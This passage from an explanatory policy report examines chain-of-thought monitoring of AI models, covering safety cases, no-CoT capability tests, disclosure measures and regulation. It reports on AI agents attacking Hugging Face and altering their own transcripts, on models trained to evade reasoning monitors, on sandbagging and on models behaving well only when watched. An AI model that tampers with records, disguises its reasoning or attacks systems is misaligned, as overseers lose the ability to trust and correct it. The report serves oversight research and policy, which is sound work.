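- what counted as a turn or an action, and which tools the model had
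- every limit on tokens, turns, actions or money, and how often the model reached it
- the cost, with the date of the prices, and the elapsed time
- whether the model uses loops, latent steps or parallel attempts, or that the developer won't disclose this
- the score without written reasoning, if the task allows such a test

### A safety case in two parts

Mistakes in these details matter more when a developer uses a test to argue that a model is safe to release. Such an argument, called a safety case, gives reasons and evidence that an AI system will probably not cause a catastrophe. Developers have mostly argued that the model couldn't cause one even if it tried. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposes an alternative for models too capable for that argument.

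The proposal combines an inability claim, that the model can't do a dangerous task without written reasoning, and a monitoring claim, that a monitor will notice if the model uses written reasoning to do it. One of Schulz's examples is a model that copies itself to a server outside its developer's control. If planning this takes more steps than the model can manage internally, it has to write some of them down, and the monitor can raise an alarm.

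Schulz builds on work by Emmons and colleagues, who distinguish reasoning text that a model needs to reach its answer from text that may only justify the answer afterwards. Emmons and colleagues found that current models report their steps faithfully when they need the text to solve the problem.

The safety case can therefore hold even if the written reasoning is an incomplete account of what the model computed. The text can contain irrelevant passages, and the model can reason silently about harmless tasks. But the safety case has to cover every route to a catastrophe. If the model could take one of those routes without readable reasoning, the developer has to rule it out by other means.

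A simple calculation shows how the claims fit together. Let s₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds without written reasoning, s₁ the chance that it succeeds only with the help of written reasoning, and m the share of those helped attempts that the monitor misses. Then

chance of undetected success ≤ s₀ + s₁ × m.

If s₀ is 0.1%, s₁ is 40% and m is 2%, the total is at most 0.9%. If s₀ rises to 10%, this maximum rises to 10.8%, and even a perfect monitor of the reasoning would lower it only to 10%.

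### Two errors in testing the inability claim

To test the inability claim, a developer gives the model the usual dangerous-capability tests but stops it from reasoning in writing. Schulz warns that the result can overestimate or underestimate the model's abilities.

Overshooting means overestimating what a model can do without written reasoning, because the test didn't fully stop the model from writing it out. Even if the reasoning section is blocked, the model can work through the problem in its reply. Undershooting means underestimating the model because the test failed to bring out its full ability. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 did better on competition mathematics with filler text in the prompt, so a test without filler would underestimate it. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

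Underestimating how much a model can reason without writing out its steps is more dangerous than overestimating it. An underestimate may lead a developer to release a model based on a false claim, whereas an overestimate may lead them to add safeguards the model doesn't need. Precautions against one error can cause the other. For example, Greenblatt marks any response with written reasoning as wrong, which prevents overestimates but can lead to underestimates.

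Most dangerous tasks take many actions, so testers can't ask for a one-letter answer. A model trying to copy itself has to write commands, and it can store intermediate results in file names or comments in its code. The model can't attempt the task if testers forbid all such text, but allowing it lets the model do some of its reasoning in writing.

An inability test should let the model reason anywhere the monitor will not read in real use. If the monitor will read only the chain of thought, the model should be free to use commands and comments as working memory during the test, because nothing else in the safety case covers them. The test should also allow as many loops or latent steps as the model will have in real use. A looped model that will run with 32 loops needs testing at 32, even though it writes no more text than it would at 4.

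### Testing the monitoring claim

For the monitoring claim, Schulz recommends a method that Emmons and colleagues used to test whether models can disguise their reasoning. They gave the models increasing help by explaining how the monitor worked, suggesting ways to hide reasoning, providing private space for planning, and searching automatically for better strategies. Finally, they trained the models directly against the monitor. Suggested strategies worked some of the time and automatic search found better ones, but the models evaded the monitor completely only after enough reinforcement learning.

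How much of this help a model must still fail with depends on how the safety case will be used. Schulz argues that if a developer relies on monitoring after release, the model should fail whatever help a prompt provides, because the model may come across descriptions of the same tricks in ordinary use. If monitoring only has to work during tests before release, the developer can keep such descriptions away from the model. The results for reinforcement learning are harder to apply because nobody has a rigorous way to compare the pressure in these experiments with the pressure in a model's normal training.

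### What rising no-CoT capability does to the argument

When Schulz wrote the paper in October 2025, the inability claim was easy to believe for large projects, because building a biological weapon or escaping from a server seemed to need far more steps than a model could take internally. GPT-6 Astra doesn't overturn this, since solving competition problems that take a strong student half an hour falls far short of planning and carrying out a project that would take experts weeks.

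A developer can no longer assume that a model would have to write down its thinking to carry out harmful acts that need only a short piece of reasoning, such as inserting a subtle flaw into a program or deciding to behave well during a test.

The usual 50% time horizon also understates the problem, because a safety case has to show that success is rare, and failing half the time isn't enough. On the example curve used earlier to explain time horizons, with a horizon of three minutes and k = 1, success falls to 1% only at

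3 × 99 = 297 minutes,

or about five hours. If the horizon rose to 30 minutes and the curve kept its shape, the 1% point would move to about 50 hours. Extending a curve so far beyond the tested tasks is unreliable, so these figures are no forecast for any real model. They do show why a developer can't rule out a two-hour task just because the model's horizon is three minutes. The developer has to test the dangerous task itself, many times.

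The results also go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's first estimates for competition mathematics put Astra's horizon at 8.6 times Sol's. If the inability claim for Sol had included a fivefold safety margin, Astra would have exceeded it. A developer would need to repeat the tests for every new model, and probably for any major change in training or in the number of loops.

Greater no-CoT capability may also weaken the monitoring claim. Emmons and colleagues gave models several aids to help them disguise their reasoning, including private planning space. A model that can plan for longer in its activations already has some of that space, although no experiment has yet shown that Astra uses it to disguise its reasoning.

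Schulz says that where the inability claim fails, the developer needs a separate argument that doesn't depend on reading the model's reasoning. For short acts of sabotage, that argument could rest on reviewing the model's actions, restricting its permissions or using probes that read its activations. Reviewing actions looks the most practical for now, and OpenAI's monitors did better with Astra than with Sol when they saw only actions and final outputs. Astra wasn't trying to avoid detection in those tests, so the result is weak evidence about models that try to avoid it.

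## What could laws and company policies measure instead of visible steps?

Laws on advanced AI mostly select models by how much computation was used to train them. That figure doesn't show how much a model computes when it answers, or how much of its reasoning people can read. Researchers and an industry body have proposed several measures that come closer to showing these things, but each leaves something out.

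### What existing rules count

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, three times as many as running the model. If the 60-layer example model, with its 30 billion active parameters, learned from 40 trillion tokens, its training took

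6 × 30 billion × 40 trillion = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is just under the EU line. Each 1,000-token answer takes another 6 × 10¹³. At a billion such answers a day, the model would use a further 10²⁵ operations in five and a half months, and none of them would count. Its legal status also wouldn't change if customers let it reason for 10,000 tokens at a time, even if the longer reasoning let it solve problems it previously couldn't.

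Computation used to generate text counts toward the total if it helps improve the model, but not if it only serves a customer. California includes reinforcement learning, during which a model writes huge numbers of practice answers. The EU Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of training data, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines follow the same principle.

Looping, or running the same layers more than once, can push a model's training compute over the threshold. If the example model ran every layer twice during training, the total would be 1.44 × 10²⁵, but a developer who put 30 billion parameters into the standard formula would report half that. An ordinary model with 60 billion active parameters would reach the same total, so the total doesn't show whether a model is looped or larger.

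Training thresholds are practical because developers can estimate a model's training compute before release, and it doesn't depend on what customers do later. Lawmakers use these thresholds to pick out models for closer inspection, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users. A measure of unwritten reasoning would probably be more useful during that inspection than as another threshold.

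For now, the EU's reporting requirements hardly cover unwritten reasoning. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market. According to TNW, the report covers evaluations and safety measures, and includes five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. Inputs and outputs are still available when a model stops reasoning in text. The code mentions chain-of-thought reasoning only in its examples of safety measures, and it sets no limit on unwritten reasoning.

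Neither state law mentions reasoning text. But SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally and to file quarterly summaries, which could include evidence about monitoring. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* points out that even if a company has assigned these duties to someone, outsiders may not be able to tell who.

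### Depth and unwritten capability

A week after OpenAI published Astra's system card, Redwood Research asked companies to report opaque serial depth in its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no readable text.

The figures would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models from six months earlier, including prototypes the company never releases. Otherwise a company could report the example model's depth of 5,160 while scaling up a looped version with a depth of 10,320. Redwood Research adds that abandoning a design is easier early in development.

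Outside evaluators would verify the figures, but might not need to see the architecture. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. The company could also express depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, with both calculated by the same published method. Pachocki's statement that Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4 is much less useful to outsiders, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture.

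Redwood Research suggests a second measure, which compares growth in capability without written reasoning to growth in overall capability. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Suppose that, in past models, the overall score rose by two points for every point gained without written reasoning. If a new architecture raises the overall score by four points, we would expect a two-point gain without written reasoning. A gain of six would suggest that the architecture disproportionately helps unwritten reasoning.

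This comparison wouldn't flag a model whose two scores rose together at the usual rate. Falling perplexity could cause this, since it increases both general and no-CoT capability, as OpenAI found. An overseer therefore also needs the no-CoT score itself, because a monitor loses the same evidence whether or not that score rose disproportionately.

Under the proposal, each company would also publish a policy on architectures that might weaken monitoring. In it, the company would explain how it identifies such designs, what evidence would show that one is harmless, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose roughly how much of its research computing and staff goes into these designs, so that outsiders could debate them before a finished model appears.

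### Five indicators of whether monitoring works

Depth describes what an architecture allows. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mostly propose measuring the reasoning text and the monitors that read it. They also audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026:

| Indicator | What a company would disclose | Audit result for all three companies |
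|---|---|---|
| Access and architecture | Raw reasoning and relevant design details, for approved outside experts | Partial |
| Naturalness | Average readability of the reasoning, from 0 to 4 | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Results of several kinds of test, before and after the later stages of training | Partial |
| Detection | Share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor | Partial |
| Uplift | How much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with actions alone | Full |

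The July version of *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Davies and Guest, called for four indicators and outside access to the reasoning. After OpenAI's disclosures about Astra, the November version made access an indicator too and added architecture details. Access to the text isn't enough, because a model may still write a chain of thought when it no longer needs one for complex reasoning.

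Davies and Bearman conclude that companies could feasibly report all five indicators, because at least one company has reported on each. The audit only partly supports this, since the disclosures for four of the five are partial. Even for uplift, the companies used different tasks and conditions, so their results are hard to compare.

Davies and Bearman chose their indicators by scoring 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including how informative each one is and whether outsiders could check it. Outside access to the reasoning scored highest, with 22 out of 25. Training pressure on the chain of thought is the best-documented cause of disguised reasoning, but it scored only 12 because outsiders can't verify it. Computation per reasoning token, which would register loops, tied with uplift at 16, but Davies and Bearman preferred uplift because it measures the benefit of monitoring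 more directly. The scores are rough, since one author assigned them and another reviewed them.

Davies and Bearman leave the choice of tests to the companies. They argue that this lets companies adopt better methods and gives them no single benchmark to train for. But it also lets a company pick the test on which its model looks best, and makes companies harder to compare. A small set of common tests alongside each company's own would reduce both problems.

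### Industry norms and the monitorability tax

Some developers had endorsed similar ideas before Astra. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published its *Issue Brief* (2026) in January. The brief recommends that companies publish monitorability evaluations, avoid training chains of thought to look nice, and use monitorability scores to guide development. It also recommends preferring architectures that need written text for long reasoning until researchers can get similar insight from activations.

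The brief contains no outside checks, and two of its recommendations apply only "all else equal", so other considerations may override them. OpenAI could therefore release a model that was harder to monitor without clearly breaking the norms. Davies and Bearman note that Astra's release drew heavy scrutiny, which suggests that disclosure affects a company's reputation. But OpenAI released the model anyway, so concern for reputation alone may not be enough to prevent such releases.

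Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the term "monitorability tax" for what it costs a developer to keep a model monitorable, compared with the benefit to society. Suppose a task costs $1.00 with readable reasoning and $0.80 without it, and readable reasoning gives the public $0.50 worth of extra safety. Society is better off if companies pay the extra $0.20, but a company that does so alone may lose customers to cheaper rivals.

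Delaney and colleagues argue that the right choice among voluntary agreements, domestic rules and international agreements depends on the size of the tax. If it is small, companies might all agree to accept it. If it is large, a law may have to make them. If foreign rivals would then take the market, governments may need an international agreement.

Nobody knows how much more computation frontier models need to reason in visible steps rather than internally, and the results from small models conflict. Huginn, which reasons internally, needed far more computation than an ordinary model that performed about as well, while the full-bandwidth transformer roughly matched an ordinary model that had taken more computation to train. Monitoring also takes computation, and TNW reports that OpenAI has put the computing overhead of monitoring its own systems at 20%.

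The UK AI Security Institute's recommendations cover more than reasoning text. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profits, and concluded in May 2026 that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode without action. They identified more than twenty ways this could happen. Taylor summarises four recommendations for developers:

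- use several kinds of oversight at once, including monitoring of reasoning and actions, evaluations and probes
- measure and forecast the properties that safety arguments rely on, such as what a model can do in one forward pass
- keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and leave the most informative evidence out of training so that it can serve as an independent check
- develop new methods in case the current ones keep getting weaker

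The recommendation to forecast addresses future models, which the other proposals mostly do not. A company may truthfully report that its current model needs written reasoning for a dangerous task, but the next model may not need it, as the jump in no-CoT capability from Sol to Astra suggests.

A company could satisfy any of these measures without making its models easier to monitor:

| What is measured | Who checks | How a company could pass anyway |
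|---|---|---|
| Training computation, under current laws | Regulators, starting from the company's estimate | Leave repeated layers out of the estimate, or spend more computation on answering |
| Opaque serial depth (Redwood Research) | Outside evaluators, through interviews and whistleblowers | Count unreadable outputs as readable, or let agents share stored activations in ways that add little depth |
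| Growth in no-CoT capability (Redwood Research) | Outside evaluators | Give the model too little practice at answering immediately |
| The five indicators (Davies and Bearman) | Experts with access to the raw reasoning | Choose favourable tests, or train the reasoning to look readable |
| Industry norms (Frontier Model Forum) | No outside body | Decide that other considerations matter more |

### Restricting architectures or testing the result

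Researchers disagree most about whether a binding rule should restrict model architectures or require measured monitorability. An architecture rule might cap the depth of computation between readable tokens. An outcome rule would allow any architecture, as long as monitors can still catch the model when it misbehaves.

The case for architecture rules is largely about timing. A company can calculate a model's depth from its design before spending anything on training, but an outcome test comes after the company has paid for the training run and wants to use the model. Its staff could then argue about whether the testers pushed the model hard enough, whether the results apply to real use, or whether extra training has fixed the problem. Because starting again with another architecture would be so expensive, the company would tend to settle these arguments in favour of release.

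Outcome tests may also reveal a problem too late. Suppose two designs both start with a no-CoT time horizon of four minutes, and the horizon doubles every year for the first and every six months for the second. After three months, the horizons are 4.8 and 5.7 minutes, and tests with wide margins of error could easily miss the difference. After two years they are 16 and 64 minutes, and by then the company may have built its products around the second design. Tests also cover only behaviour that someone has thought of, whereas readable reasoning sometimes reveals a problem nobody was looking for.

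However, architecture is only a rough guide to what overseers care about. No open-weight model in Sheffield and colleagues' survey exceeded a depth of 17,000. Suppose a law capped depth at twice that level, 34,000. The example model with 1,000 latent steps would be far over the limit, at more than five million, but it would pass with two loops (10,320) or four latent steps (20,640). If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra would probably pass too. A cap at this level would prevent a sudden move to very long hidden reasoning, but not the kind of decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported in 2026.

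A stricter cap on depth would block more designs, including some harmless ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, gets a quarter of its depth from a procedure that could hardly do any hidden reasoning. No cap on depth would stop better pretraining from increasing what models can do without a chain of thought.

An outcome rule avoids these problems because it allows any design that overseers can monitor. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include actions, outputs and any other available evidence, so a company could make up for less readable reasoning with better probes or closer checks on actions. Test results may also be more likely than a theoretical objection to convince a company to drop a promising design.

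The two approaches can work together. As Davies and Bearman describe it, Shah and Dragan's proposal, published by Google DeepMind, would require developers to show that any move away from written reasoning doesn't make a model harder to monitor. Depth would show which designs need this proof, ideally while they are still small prototypes, and tests would provide it. Combining the two seems better than using either rule alone, as long as models of ordinary depth also have to pass the tests.

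### What investigators need after an incident

Readable reasoning also matters after something has gone wrong. O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that better capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutiny. They begin with the incidents of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The investigation of that attack supports their concern. Henry (2026) recounts in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, along with the agents' message board. A log of actions can show that an agent broke into a system, but it may not show whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or planned the attack. Anyone deciding whether the developer was careless would want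 to know which it was, and whether there were warnings the developer could have read.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable. The agents had looked for ways to edit them, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

Accountability therefore depends on records as well as on architecture. Taylor recommends keeping logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. A law could also require companies to keep tamper-proof copies of reasoning text and to preserve any model involved in a serious incident. Companies would still need to monitor models while they run. OpenAI's monitoring system wasn't running during the attack, and the company says the system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents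 got into Hugging Face.

### Reading activations instead

If a model's text reveals less, overseers could read its activations. Henry notes that neither METR's 91-page report on the attack nor OpenAI's 51-page one mentions activations or interpretability, so the model's internal computation may have been readable but never examined. A model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching can pass an ordinary test, but it is not obvious that it could fool someone who reads its activations. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to get better at hiding that they have recognised a test, which would make evidence from activations more valuable.

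However, the tools are not yet reliable enough for laws and company policies to depend on. Taylor reports that developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced methods remain experimental. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. The Hugging Face attack involved these conditions. Even the probe that beat the text readers in Anwar and colleagues' experiment was often wrong.

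The tools justify funding research and letting approved evaluators examine activations, but they don't yet justify exempting a company from keeping its model's reasoning readable. An exemption could depend on a test in which investigators who can read the activations but not the text detect planted misbehaviour as reliably as investigators who can read the text of an ordinary model. Even then, knowing how a model reached a decision wouldn't settle whether the company should have let the model make it.

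### Trade secrets and outside checks

Most of these measures require companies to show outsiders something they would rather keep secret. Rivals could use raw reasoning to train competing models, and a company could lose its technical lead if its architecture leaked. Davies and Bearman scored architecture details only 2 out of 5 for how likely companies were to agree to disclose them.

Publishing all the reasoning could also make it less useful. The Frontier Model Forum refrains from recommending public disclosure because companies might then feel pressure to clean up the text, which would remove evidence that overseers need. This argument is sound, although it also suits companies that want to protect their secrets. It doesn't apply to confidential access for evaluators.

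Such access already exists on a small scale. Davies and Bearman report that developers gave METR raw chains of thought from internal models for a pilot risk assessment. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning for specific checks. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architecture information that is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns that leaks are a serious danger. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its safety claims. The first of those claims is that monitors cover all internal use, and the Hugging Face attack showed that this should not be assumed. OpenAI has agreed to a first pilot.

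Having evaluators work inside the company reduces the risk of leaks, but evaluators who depend on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it. The company can also withdraw from a voluntary arrangement when the results become inconvenient. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments start building ways to verify monitorability now, before deciding whether to regulate it. Governments that wait until they have passed a law may have to rely on the companies' own measurements to enforce it.
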